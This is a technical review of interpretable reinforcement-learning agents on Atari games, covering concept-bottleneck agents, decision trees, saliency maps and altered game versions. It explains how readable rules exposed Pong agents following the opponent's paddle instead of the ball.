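Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with pixel agents on nine Atari games. The table gives average scores over three training runs, along with reference scores for random play and a human player. "v4" and "v5" are versions of the game settings, and the SCoBots played v5.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | pixel agent, v5 | pixel agent, v4 | random play | human |
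|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 51.4 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 68 | 20,182 |
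| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

On the v5 settings, the unguided SCoBots beat the pixel agents in seven games, tied in Skiing and scored slightly lower in Freeway. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots are competitive with pixel agents, but this depends heavily on the v5 results. On v4, the pixel agents beat the unguided SCoBots in every game except Bowling, Tennis and Skiing, where the scores are practically the same. The pixel agents scored almost 17 times as much in Kangaroo and nearly five times as much in Asterix.

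The v5 column differs from the v4 column in using sticky actions and in holding each action for five frames instead of four. The v4 agents also trained with rewards clipped to −1, 0 or 1. Delfosse and colleagues trained the SCoBots without clipping and did the same with the v5 pixel agents to keep the comparison fair. Clipping is standard for pixel agents, so removing it may have put them at a disadvantage, but the table doesn't separate its effect from that of the sticky actions. The table also doesn't include SCoBots trained on v4, so the gap in Kangaroo doesn't show that SCoBots would lose to pixel agents under the v4 settings.

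In the table, a network with 64 units per layer learns these games from a list of concepts about as well as a much larger image network does under the same conditions. Some of the scores are poor. In Seaquest, the best agent gets about 12 percent of the way from random play to the human score. In Skiing, the unguided SCoBot and the v5 pixel agent have exactly the same average and spread, and both do worse than random play, so they probably settled on the same bad behaviour. The guided SCoBots' large gains in Skiing and Kangaroo come partly from extra rewards that people added.

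These also appear to be the networks' scores. Delfosse and colleagues tested each agent every 500,000 frames during training, kept the best version and gave it a final test of 20 games. The tree does not exist until training is over, so a separate score is needed to show how well the readable version plays.

### Why trees need the relations

An ordinary tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it depends more on the relational concepts than a network does, since a network can subtract one coordinate from another itself. Kohler and colleagues plotted which action a PPO network chose in Pong for different pairs of coordinates, and many of the boundaries between actions were diagonal. An ordinary tree can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. The paddle in Pong can move over 156 pixels, so a staircase with 10-pixel steps needs about 16 steps, and each step takes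 at least one comparison. In their Atari tests, no ordinary tree came close to the networks' scores, however many nodes it had. Trees that could also compare the difference between two numbers with a threshold did much better.

They solved this by adding all the differences automatically, which turns a state with p numbers into a table with p(p + 1) columns. Seaquest's 172 numbers became 29,756 columns, and the program ran out of memory in the games with the most numbers. Many of the numbers never change, such as the horizontal positions of the two paddles in Pong. After Kohler and colleagues removed these, Seaquest had 54 numbers and 2,970 columns.

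A SCoBot avoids most of this because a person chooses the relations in advance, but its tree then depends on that person choosing the right ones. If the list leaves out a distance that the network can compute from its inputs, the network will still play well, but the tree will need a staircase of splits to imitate it.

### Other kinds of readable policy

Kohler and colleagues' method, INTERPRETER, copies a network into a tree, much as VIPER does, and then converts the tree into a short Python program. People can read and edit the program's rules, such as "if the ball's height minus the paddle's height is above 3, move down". With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their networks in six of eight Atari games. Tennis was the clear failure, and Kohler and colleagues had to write one program for each side of the net and a rule to switch between them. On simulated robots, the programs matched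 the networks for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper.

In Seaquest, the player gets no reward for each diver brought to the surface, so neither the network nor the program learned to bring them up. Kohler and colleagues corrected the program by adding a single line that makes the submarine surface as soon as it has picked up a diver. The program then saved at least one diver in 98.5 percent of cases, compared with 18.6 percent before.

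Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, express the agent's policy as logic rules. One rule from their system, NUDGE, makes the agent go right if it has no key and the key is to its right. Each condition has a probability instead of being true or false, so two objects can be "close by" to a degree. To find rules, NUDGE starts with very simple ones, adds one condition at a time, and keeps those whose actions best match a trained network's. It then gives each rule a weight and trains the weights by reinforcement learning.

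Because of this last step, NUDGE's rules are the agent itself rather than a copy of one. To understand them, a reader has to consider their weights as much as their wording. In Loot, a game about finding the right key for each chest, the trained rules scored 5.66, but the same rules with all weights set to 1 scored 0.51, slightly less than random play.

NUDGE did well in games that require reasoning about relations. In a variant of a fish game, the agent had to judge other fish by colour instead of size. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues replaced "is bigger" with "same colour" in the rules, without retraining, and NUDGE scored 3.26. A neural network trained on the original game scored −0.37, but nobody can edit a network this way, so the comparison mainly shows that editable rules are convenient.

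On Atari, NUDGE scored 6,259 in Asterix and 21.4 in Freeway, using rules that an expert had helped choose. Its Asterix score is higher than either SCoBot's, and its Freeway score is about a third lower, although the two studies trained their agents differently. NUDGE's rules can only use concepts that someone has defined, such as "close by".

INSIGHT, which Luo and colleagues published in 2024, turns the network into polynomial equations over the objects' coordinates and then uses a language model to explain them in words. The equations are exact, but Kohler and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, do not consider them readable. They also suspect that the explanations draw more on the language model's prior knowledge of the game than on the polynomials. That would be a serious problem for finding shortcuts. If a Pong agent followed the opponent's paddle, the language model might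 still say that it follows the ball, because that is what a Pong player should do.

Grandien and colleagues also mention BlendRL, which combines logic rules with a neural network so that the agent can still play when the available concepts are not enough. A person can read only the part of the agent's play that the rules decide. A high score does not show how large that part is, and the network could be using a shortcut in the rest.

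Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate the Pong policies of INTERPRETER, NUDGE, INSIGHT and SCoBots on how easily they could tell which inputs matter, how the policy uses them, and whether the agent acts correctly for the right reasons. INTERPRETER received the best ratings, followed by NUDGE. The study is small, comes from INTERPRETER's own developers and covers a single game. It also measured only the practitioners' impressions. A stronger test would check whether people can predict what each agent will do in a new situation.

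Size can make any of these forms unreadable. VIPER's 769-node Pong tree has 385 endpoints, so a typical decision would take about nine questions even if the tree were perfectly balanced. A person can follow one such decision, but checking the whole policy means reading 385 rules, one for each endpoint. For the HalfCheetah robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. Grandien and colleagues say the same of their own rules, which were numerous, had long lists of conditions and sometimes contradicted one another.

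### Whether the copy matches the network

To judge how well the tree copies the network, a reader needs to know how often the two choose the same action. Delfosse and colleagues do not report this for the SCoBots, and Grandien and colleagues compared scores instead. They tested two-layer networks with the full list of concepts. When the objects came from the game's memory, the rules scored 1.8 points less than the network in Boxing and 12.6 less in Pong. When a detector found the objects, the rules scored 13.2 and 24.4 points less. Grandien and colleagues had expected simpler networks to be easier to copy, but with one hidden layer and objects from memory, the Pong network scored 17.0 and its rules −15.8. Those rules therefore reveal very little about why the network wins.

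Similar scores do not prove that the two policies agree, either. Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong game with one paddle at the bottom of the screen and a wall at the top. Both their network and a 31-node tree got the maximum score in 50 test games. The researchers then used a program to search for starting positions from which the tree would lose, and it found one. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The network did not have this flaw. Someone reading the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly concluded that it did, and might also have missed any faults that only the network had.

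Their Atari Pong experiment has a less obvious problem. The network learned from the screen image, which includes the opponent, but the tree received only seven numbers about the ball and the agent's own paddle, and none about the opponent.

The tree still won every point. If the network was relying on the opponent's paddle, the tree could have imitated it by using the ball, since the heights of the two are closely correlated. A reader of the tree would then have wrongly concluded that the network follows the ball. A copy can therefore hide a shortcut if it lacks information the original has.

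The same problem limits any agreement rate measured in ordinary games. A policy that follows the opponent and one that follows the ball choose the same action in most Pong frames, so a tree could agree with its network 95 percent of the time and still follow the wrong one. Agreement is more informative in altered games, where the two cues differ. It should also be measured separately in states where a wrong action loses a lot of reward, because the corridor policy that always walked left had a very high agreement rate and earned no reward.

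The simplest way around these problems is to use the tree itself as the agent. Its rules then describe the agent exactly, and the only drawback is the difference in score between the tree and the network. Trees are also much easier to check. For five Pong states, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action, and each calculation took under three seconds. A comparable calculation for a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

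If the network plays the game, the tree is only a hypothesis about how the network decides, and someone has to test it on the network itself. Bastani and colleagues repaired their simplified Pong tree by adding one question at the top and then proved that the repaired tree never loses, but neither the repair nor the proof applies to the network.

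## Reading the rules: how the Pong shortcut was found

To read a decision, a person pauses the game, looks up the concept values in that frame, and follows the tree's questions from the top to an action. The questions along this path are the complete reason for the action.

### A decision that makes sense

In Skiing, the player steers a skier down a slope between pairs of flags. Delfosse and colleagues show part of a guided SCoBot's tree next to a frame from the game. The tree tests the skier's orientation and sideways velocity and the positions of the flags. For this frame, the last test on the path is D(Player, Flag1).x > 15, where D(a, b).x is the horizontal distance in pixels from object a to object b. The left flag is more than 15 pixels to the skier's right, so the agent goes right.

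The frame makes clear that this is sensible, because the skier has to get past the left flag to pass between the two. The move alone would not have shown that the agent had a sensible reason, since an agent that had simply learned to go right at this point of the run would have done the same. The rule also predicts what happens in other frames. If the flag were only 10 pixels away, the answer would be no and the agent would follow a different branch. But a path explains only the states that lead to the same endpoint, so one sensible decision is little evidence about the rest of the tree.

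### The question about the opponent's paddle

Delfosse and colleagues' poster shows six tests from the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot playing Pong. In the decision they highlight, the agent moves up because D(Enemy, Player).y is above 8. This distance is positive when the agent's paddle is lower on the screen than the opponent's, so the agent moves up because its paddle is the lower one, which is an odd reason in a game about hitting a ball.

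The table lists the answers to all six questions for an invented frame in which the agent's paddle is 110 pixels from the top of the screen, the opponent's is 98 and the ball is 101.

| Question | Value in this frame | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| D(Ball, Player).y > −3 | 9 | yes |
| D(Ball, Player).y > 58 | 9 | no |
| D(Ball, Player).y > 63 | 9 | no |
| D(Ball, Player).y > 72 | 9 | no |
| Player.y ≤ 116 | 110 | yes |
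| D(Enemy, Player).y > 8 | 12 | yes |

Four of the six questions are about the ball, so the agent doesn't ignore it completely. Delfosse and colleagues write that it ignores the ball's position "at least to a certain degree". The question with the −3 threshold tests whether the ball is lower than the paddle. When the ball is level with the paddle or higher, the other three only detect balls that are at least 58 pixels away. In the invented frame, the ball could be at any height from 52 to 112 without changing a single answer, but the last answer changes if the opponent's paddle moves down just 4 pixels. Judging by these six questions, the agent uses the ball for a rough idea of the situation and the opponent's paddle for finer positioning.

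This rule led the researchers to look at how the opponent moves. They found that the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. When they hid the opponent without stopping it from playing, both the SCoBots and the pixel agents fell to about the level of random play.

Delfosse and colleagues describe the shortcut as previously unknown, but Neuwirth and Riley (2021) had come close to finding it in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*. They wanted a Pong agent that people could play against in museum-style exhibits, and they built their own version of the game to train it. In one setting, the computer opponent always followed the ball, as they noted the Atari opponent does. In the other, it followed the ball only when the ball was coming towards it, and otherwise moved up or down at random.

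Pixel agents trained against the first opponent often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. Against the second opponent or a person, the same agents did no better than random play. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. They had to infer this from the scores, whereas the opponent's paddle appears by name in the SCoBot's tree. The 2024 discovery therefore mainly showed how easily a person can find such a cue in readable rules.

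### How closely the opponent follows the ball

To measure the connection, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in every tenth frame, which gives 10,000 pairs. They calculated three correlation coefficients:

- The Pearson coefficient, which measures how close the pairs are to a straight line, was 99.6 percent.
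- The Spearman coefficient, which does the same for the ranks of the values, was 99.5 percent.
- The Kendall coefficient was 96.4 percent. It compares every pair of frames and subtracts the share in which the two heights change in opposite directions from the share in which they change in the same direction. Leaving ties aside, the ball and the paddle moved the same way in about 98 percent of comparisons.

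Kohler and colleagues give 99.9 percent for the same relationship, but do not explain how they measured it.

An illustrative calculation shows what this means for an agent that copies the opponent. Suppose that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are both spread evenly over the 156 pixels that the agent's paddle can cover. Each then has a standard deviation of 156/√12, or about 45 pixels. If the two have the same average and a correlation ρ of 0.996, the standard deviation of the gap between them is

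45 × √(2 × (1 − ρ)) = 45 × √0.008 ≈ 4 pixels

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high, so it meets the centre of the ball whenever the gap is at most 8 pixels, which is two standard deviations. If the gaps follow a bell curve, this happens about 95 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.999, the typical gap would be 2 pixels and the paddle would almost never miss.

Copying the opponent therefore earns almost the same reward as following the ball. Suppose an agent that follows the ball never misses, and every point takes one return. That agent wins 21–0, while one that copies the opponent loses about one point in 20 and scores about 20. The unguided SCoBots' average Pong score was 17.2 with a spread of 1.9, so a one-point difference would be hard to notice. The gap would grow with longer rallies. If each point took three returns, the copying agent would lose about 14 percent of the points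 and score about 17.5.

The calculation ignores the delay in the opponent's movements and assumes that the agent can copy them instantly. The correlation also comes from random play, in which few rallies last long. A trained agent hits steep shots that the opponent can't reach, and the two heights then differ a lot, but this happens while the ball flies away from the agent, when the agent's paddle position matters least. The shortcut may therefore hurt the agent less in real games than the average gap suggests.

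None of this explains why the agent would prefer the paddle to the ball. Delfosse and colleagues blame the ball's flickering, but that is a doubtful cause for SCoBots, which read the game's memory. Neuwirth and Riley do have some evidence that visibility matters for pixel agents. Their ball was originally 2 pixels wide, and shrinking the image for the network made the ball blink in and out on some paths, so they enlarged it. In a separate experiment they enlarged it further, to 6 pixels, and the resulting agent outperformed all their others and could compete with a person. For SCoBots, chance alone may determine which of two nearly identical cues ends up in the rules.

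### Why importance maps looked right

The usual way to inspect a pixel agent is an importance map, also known as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that affect the agent's decision. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a popular way of making them. Their program blurs a small spot in the current frame, runs the network again, and measures how much its output changes:

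S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here, I is the original input, I′ is the input with the blurred spot, and π is the scores the network gives the possible actions before converting them into probabilities. The program repeats this for spots 5 pixels apart and colours each spot by its value of S.

Delfosse and colleagues made importance maps for Pong agents trained with DQN, a method that learns Q-values. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from agents trying to hit the ball past their opponent. But the agents couldn't return the ball once the opponent was hidden. The group summarizes this as "Heatmaps are not enough" on its TU Darmstadt web page, *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*.

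The maps can be accurate and still mislead a viewer, because they show which pixels matter but not how the network uses them. For example, an agent might use the ball's horizontal position to decide when to move and the opponent's vertical position to decide where to move. Blurring the ball would change the agent's output a lot, so the map would highlight the ball even though the agent never uses the ball's vertical position. A tree has separate concepts for the ball's horizontal position and its vertical distance from the paddle, so a reader can see which of them the agent uses.

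Saliency maps of different Pong agents can also suggest very different strategies. The agent that Greydanus and colleagues trained won more than 95 percent of its games, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent by learning a precise series of moves that worked against it. The Darmstadt group later found something similar, but the earlier map didn't show that the opponent's paddle was the cue.

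The ball may also have been missing from that map because the agent's network had a memory of earlier frames and the program blurred only the current one. If the network could work out roughly where the ball was from the earlier frames, blurring it once would have changed little. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters and did some preliminary experiments on it.

Maps work better when the wrong cue is in a strange place. In another experiment, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to rely on pixels added at the top of the screen, which showed a stronger agent's move. Non-experts could use the maps to detect these agents. A bright patch in an otherwise meaningless strip of the screen is suspicious, but a bright opponent in Pong isn't, because a good player might also watch the opponent.

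Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already criticised how researchers used these maps. In 11 of the 90 papers they searched, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on importance maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with an experiment to test it. Some were impossible to disprove, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

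They tested three such explanations themselves, using versions of Atari games in which they could change the positions of objects or the score:

- In Breakout, the maps highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which seemed to confirm the popular idea that agents aim for such tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways so that the tunnel was somewhere else, the highlighting did not follow it consistently.
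- In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player. The researchers froze the score, randomised it, reset it at intervals or made it count down. The agent's play got worse by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed.
- Enemies in Amidar seemed to light up when they came close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed almost no such relationship, and neither did moving the enemies closer or further away.

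Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then changing the game to test them. They also propose that each hypothesis follow a fixed form, naming the highlighted objects, what the agent has learned about them, and the resulting behaviour. For the Pong agents, one hypothesis might be that the ball is highlighted because the agent has learned to track its height, and so moves its paddle to meet it. A tester could disprove this by moving the ball while keeping the opponent still.

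The same advice applies to decision trees. A path shows exactly which comparisons produced an action, but "the agent follows its opponent" is still a person's summary of many paths. The tree's advantage is that a tester can see from its thresholds what to change and by how much.

### What a reader can miss

Because the two cues in Pong are nearly identical, another agent trained on the same game may rely mainly on the ball instead of the opponent's paddle. Kohler and colleagues print a complete Pong program that they copied from their own network, which also got its objects from the game's memory. The program scores 15.5. Three of its six conditions use the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball, and only one uses the opponent's height. That distance is also the most important input in their analysis of their Pong programs.

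That condition applies only when the ball is roughly in the opponent's half and the agent's paddle is not far above the ball. If the opponent is low, the agent moves up, and otherwise it moves down, so it tends to move in the direction opposite to the opponent's position. A reader who only searches the program for "Enemy" would find the cue but might misunderstand how the agent uses it.

A tree can easily switch from one cue to the other. In the illustrative calculation above, the ball and the opponent's paddle would be on different sides of the middle of the screen in only about 2 percent of frames. If an algorithm built a tree from 10,000 frames and split them by height, about 200 frames would determine whether it used the ball's height or the paddle's. Further down the tree, where fewer frames are left, the choice might depend on a handful. Someone who retrains an agent therefore has to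 read the new rules instead of assuming that the earlier diagnosis still holds.

Readers can also find shortcuts by looking for missing concepts. In Kohler and colleagues' programs for Seaquest and Kangaroo, the most important inputs did not include the divers or the baby kangaroo that the player is supposed to rescue. The researchers watched the agents play and saw them fighting sharks and monkeys instead. But the reader has to know what the game is about, and a missing concept is harder to notice than an unexpected one.

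Size is the more obvious obstacle, as with VIPER's 769-node Pong tree. *SPOT* (2025), a paper on training decision trees for reinforcement learning, argues that a person can follow a tree by hand if its depth or number of endpoints is limited. Depth matters more when following a single decision, because the longest path in a tree with 64 endpoints could have anywhere from 6 to 63 questions.

The rules can be hard to read even when each one is short. Kohler and colleagues printed a SCoBot's Pong policy as if–then rules for their survey of practitioners. One condition requires the straight-line distance between the player and the ball to be at most −1.2444. The threshold is negative because the inputs had been rescaled, so a reader has to convert it back to pixels to understand the rule. The reader also has to know that LEFT moves the paddle down and RIGHT moves it up.

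Researchers often use a tree's size to estimate how readable it is. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts endpoints and finds that cutting branches doesn't reduce reward at first, but cutting too many hurts performance. It notes that only controlled studies with people could show whether the smaller trees are easier to understand. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures how much time and memory a policy needs to choose an action, because studies with people are expensive. It also notes that earlier user studies found ordinary trees easier to understand than trees whose questions combine several inputs. A SCoBot's distances combine several inputs too, but each distance has a familiar name, which probably makes it easier to understand.

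Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) use a more direct test in *ReShap*. They show people a state from an Atari game and the readable policy, and ask which action the agent will take. This checks whether a person can follow a path through the policy, but not whether they would recognise a shortcut. The policies in that study use 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen, rather than named objects, so a participant could answer every question correctly without knowing whether the agent was reacting to a ghost or a pellet.

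## Altering the game to test the shortcut

The SCoBot's tree includes a question about the opponent's paddle, which is reason to suspect a shortcut but doesn't show how much the agent depends on that paddle. Following the ball and following the opponent earn nearly the same score in ordinary Pong, so telling them apart requires a version of the game where the ball and the opponent's paddle are at different heights. In that version, an agent that follows the ball should do about as well as before, while one that follows the opponent should start to lose.

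### Rewriting the game's memory

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced software for making altered versions of Atari games, starting with 50 variations on 16 games. The Atari benchmark does not come with the games' source code, so researchers cannot edit the opponent's behaviour directly. HackAtari instead overwrites bytes in the console's memory while a game runs. It builds on OCAtari, which reads the same bytes to list the game's objects.

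Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, is a simple example. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive side by side.

Pong is harder because two cells, 21 and 50, hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting cell 50 achieves nothing, since the game never uses the new value and replaces it at the next step. Overwriting cell 21 does change how the opponent plays. To make the lazy enemy, which stands still while the ball flies towards the agent, HackAtari does the following at every step:

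1. It compares the ball's current position with its previous one to see which way the ball is flying.
2. If the ball is flying towards the agent, it resets the opponent's paddle to the height at which the paddle last hit the ball.
3. If the ball is flying towards the opponent, it leaves the memory alone, and the opponent follows the ball as usual.

Suppose the opponent hits the ball at a height of 98 pixels and the ball reaches the agent's side at 150. In the ordinary game, the opponent would have followed the ball down to about 150, and an agent copying it would be in the right place. The lazy enemy stays at 98, so the copying agent waits about 50 pixels too high and misses, because its paddle is only 16 pixels tall. An agent that follows the ball is unaffected, and the game may even be easier for it because the opponent has further to go when the ball comes back.

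The hidden enemy modification removes the opponent from the list of objects that OCAtari produces, without changing the game. The opponent still appears on the screen, but an agent that reads the list can no longer find it. HackAtari's *Modifications* page describes this as an "object detection modification" that does not work for the standard pixel agent supplied with the software.

Some alterations are imperfect. For example, HackAtari can remove all the enemies from Seaquest, but stray projectiles sometimes still kill the player, and the developers have not found a fix.

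### Whether the altered games are harder

An agent might do badly in an altered game only because the game is harder. One way to check is to train a new agent on the altered version. In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues trained pixel agents with PPO for 10 million frames, three times for each version. Agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 on it and −12.6 against the lazy enemy. Agents trained against the lazy enemy scored 18.1 against it, so the altered game is at least as easy to learn.

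This check is not always conclusive. In a version of Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, ordinary agents fell from 1,838 points to 0, but agents trained on that version also scored 0. Human scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200 because nothing stopped players from climbing to the top. The agents presumably never climbed far enough to learn that climbing earns points. Their failure shows that they had not learned to reach the top, but not that a misleading cue was the cause.

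The other check is to have people play both the ordinary and altered versions. Delfosse and colleagues averaged the scores of at least three people per game. In Pong, people scored −13.7 in the ordinary version and −12.2 against the lazy enemy. They also scored higher in the altered versions of the other games, except for a version of Boxing where the player can only punch with one arm. Their average there fell from 0.6 to −12.8, so this version is probably harder.

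The same group ran a larger human study for a paper published in May 2025. They recruited 160 adults online and assigned each to one of 15 games. Participants practised the ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. They received £7 plus a score-based bonus of up to £3. The researchers excluded people who had stopped playing or had technical problems. The paper gives the number remaining as 128 in one place and 134 in another, or about nine per game.

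The average score was higher in the altered version for 13 of the 15 games. In Pong, it rose from −15.2 to −12.2. It fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars replace two of the banks, and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze is different. It is therefore doubtful that these two alterations simplify the games.

Scores in the other games may have risen partly through practice, since everyone played the altered version last. Some altered versions also give more points. In Asterix, a player that presses buttons at random scored 219 points in the ordinary game and 2,063 in the altered one. The Pong scores are also uncertain because so few people played each game, with 95 percent confidence intervals of −18 to −10 in the ordinary game and −17 to −6 against the lazy enemy.

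The study therefore supports only the claim that people do not do noticeably worse against the lazy enemy. They lost badly in both versions. Their −12.2 is about what the pixel agents in the HackAtari paper scored after their collapse, but the people had been just as bad before the change.

### The 2024 results and the larger comparison

When the opponent was hidden in the first test of the Pong shortcut, the SCoBots and the pixel agents of Delfosse and colleagues both fell to about the level of random play.

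The May 2025 study tested many more kinds of agent against the lazy enemy. The researchers trained each agent only on the ordinary game, then had it play 30 games of each version without further training. They repeated this for three training runs and reported the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, so a few very good or very bad games have little effect.

Agents that start from different scores are hard to compare directly. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure of how much of its performance an agent keeps:

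share kept = (altered score − lowest possible score) / (ordinary score − lowest possible score)

The lowest possible score in Pong is −21. An agent whose score falls from 18 to −15 therefore keeps (−15 + 21) / (18 + 21), or about 15 percent, of its points above that minimum. The table applies this formula to the rounded Pong scores from the May 2025 study.

| Agent | Input | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy | Share kept |
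|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | screen image | 18 | −15 | 15% |
| DQN | screen image | 19 | −15 | 15% |
| i-DQN | screen image | 19 | −18 | 8% |
| M-DQN | screen image | 20 | −16 | 12% |
| C51 | screen image | 5 | −13 | 31% |
| IMPALA | screen image | 9 | 6 | 90% |
| object masks | image showing only the objects | 18 | 12 | 85% |
| binary masks | objects as plain white boxes | 19 | 12 | 83% |
| class masks | boxes shaded by type of object | 19 | 3 | 60% |
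| planes | a separate image for each type of object | 19 | 17 | 95% |
| object-vector agent | list of objects | 19 | −20 | 3% |
| SCoBot | list of objects and relations | 16 | 17 | 103% |

The i-DQN, M-DQN and C51 agents use variants of DQN, and IMPALA is designed for training on many machines at once. The bottom six agents all learned with PPO, so they differ from the PPO pixel agent mainly in their input.

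Five of the six pixel agents lost most of their performance. The lazy enemy is visible and looks the same as in training, so the losses were not caused by anything missing from the screen. The exception was IMPALA, whose score fell only from 9 to 6, with overlapping confidence intervals. A pixel agent therefore does not have to depend on the opponent, although the experiment does not show why IMPALA lost less. IMPALA was a weaker player than the PPO and DQN agents in the ordinary game.

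The object-vector agent, which had exact positions for all three objects, performed worst. A list of objects makes both the ball and the opponent easy to find, and the network can use either. The four agents that saw the same objects as masked images kept between 60 and 95 percent of their performance. Knowing which objects are on the screen is therefore not enough to prevent the shortcut, and how the agent receives them seems to matter a lot.

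### Whether the SCoBot could see its opponent

The SCoBot's score of 17 may be strong evidence for concept bottlenecks, depending on whether the agent had the opponent among its concepts. The results table calls it only a SCoBot, without specifying whether it was guided or unguided. If a person had removed the opponent from its concepts, the lazy enemy could not have misled it. The result would then confirm that removing a cue stops an agent from using it, but it would not be evidence about agents that still have the cue.

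The 2024 results make removal the more likely explanation. Unguided SCoBots fell to the level of random play when the opponent was hidden, and one of their trees compared the opponent's height with the agent's own. An agent with that rule should also struggle against the lazy enemy. But an unguided SCoBot retrained from scratch might have relied on the ball instead, as the Pong program printed by Kohler and colleagues mostly did.

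Guided and unguided SCoBots score about the same in ordinary Pong, so those scores can't distinguish them. Scores in other ordinary games do suggest that the 2025 agents were not simply those from the 2024 paper. The 2025 SCoBots scored 51 in Boxing and 883 in Asterix, while the 2024 SCoBots averaged 97.1 in Boxing without guidance and 69.0 with it, and more than 5,000 in Asterix either way. The 2025 researchers took some of their agents from earlier work and trained others themselves, and they may also have tested the trees instead of the networks.

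The confidence interval printed for the SCoBot, 15 to −19, does not contain the average of 17 and is probably a misprint for 15 to 19. If so, all three training runs probably coped well with the lazy enemy. That result fits better with an agent that could not see the opponent than with one that happened to choose the ball.

### Stopped cars and a red paddle

Agents also failed after harmless changes to games other than Pong. In one altered version of Freeway, all the cars stand still and the chicken can walk straight across the road. In another, the cars stand still at the side of the screen. In an altered version of Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the paddle and ball are red. The table shows results for three of the agents, and human scores for the versions that people played.

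| Game | PPO pixel agent | object-vector agent | SCoBot | people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, ordinary | 31 | 31 | 30 | 18 |
| Freeway, cars stopped in the road | 7.6 | 0 | 41 | 36 |
| Freeway, cars stopped at the side | 39 | 0 | 41 | not tested |
| Breakout, ordinary | 391 | 38 | 21 | 8 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 4 | 38 | 21 | 10 |

When the cars were stopped, people doubled their score and the SCoBot gained 11 points. The object-vector agent never crossed the road. It might have learned to set off when a car reaches a certain position, which never happens if the cars stand still, but the scores are not enough to confirm this.

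The pixel agent did badly when the cars stopped in the road but better than usual when they stopped at the side. It can therefore cope with stationary cars, depending on where they stop. Two versions of the game that both stop the cars can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent.

In Breakout, changing the paddle's colour made the pixel agent useless, even though the colour does not affect how the game works and people did about as well as before. Turning the bricks red instead did not hurt the pixel agent, which scored 413. It apparently recognised the paddle or the ball partly by colour or brightness. The object-vector agent and the SCoBot were unaffected because they use positions from the game's memory, which do not change with the paddle's colour.

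### A conflicting result from 2026

Derstroff and colleagues tested five kinds of agent in Pong with the enemy hidden. They trained each kind on ordinary Pong for 40 million frames, repeated the training five times and tested every agent in ten games. Two kinds received absolute coordinates, which give each object's position on the screen. Two others received relative coordinates, which give each object's position measured from the agent's paddle. One kind in each pair used a transformer, a type of network that can process a list of objects in any order.

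| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Hidden enemy | Shifted screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| pixel agent | 17 | 17 | −19 |
| object-vector agent, absolute coordinates | 18 | −19 | −9 |
| transformer, absolute coordinates | 18 | −20 | −15 |
| object-vector agent, relative coordinates | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| transformer, relative coordinates | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Hiding the opponent did not lower the pixel agent's average score. In 2024, pixel agents fell to the level of random play in what sounds like the same test. At face value, the newer result would mean that pixel agents do not need to see the opponent and that the shortcut affects only agents with absolute coordinates.

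The alteration most likely never changed the images the pixel agent saw. Derstroff and colleagues list the modification they used as "hidden_enemy", which HackAtari describes as an object detection modification. If it only removes the opponent from the object list, the pixel agent played ordinary Pong both times, so its two scores of 17 are unsurprising. The performance of the 2024 pixel agents did collapse, so their images must have changed in some way, perhaps because an earlier version of the software also hid the paddle on the screen. None of the studies tests this explanation, but it needs the fewest assumptions.

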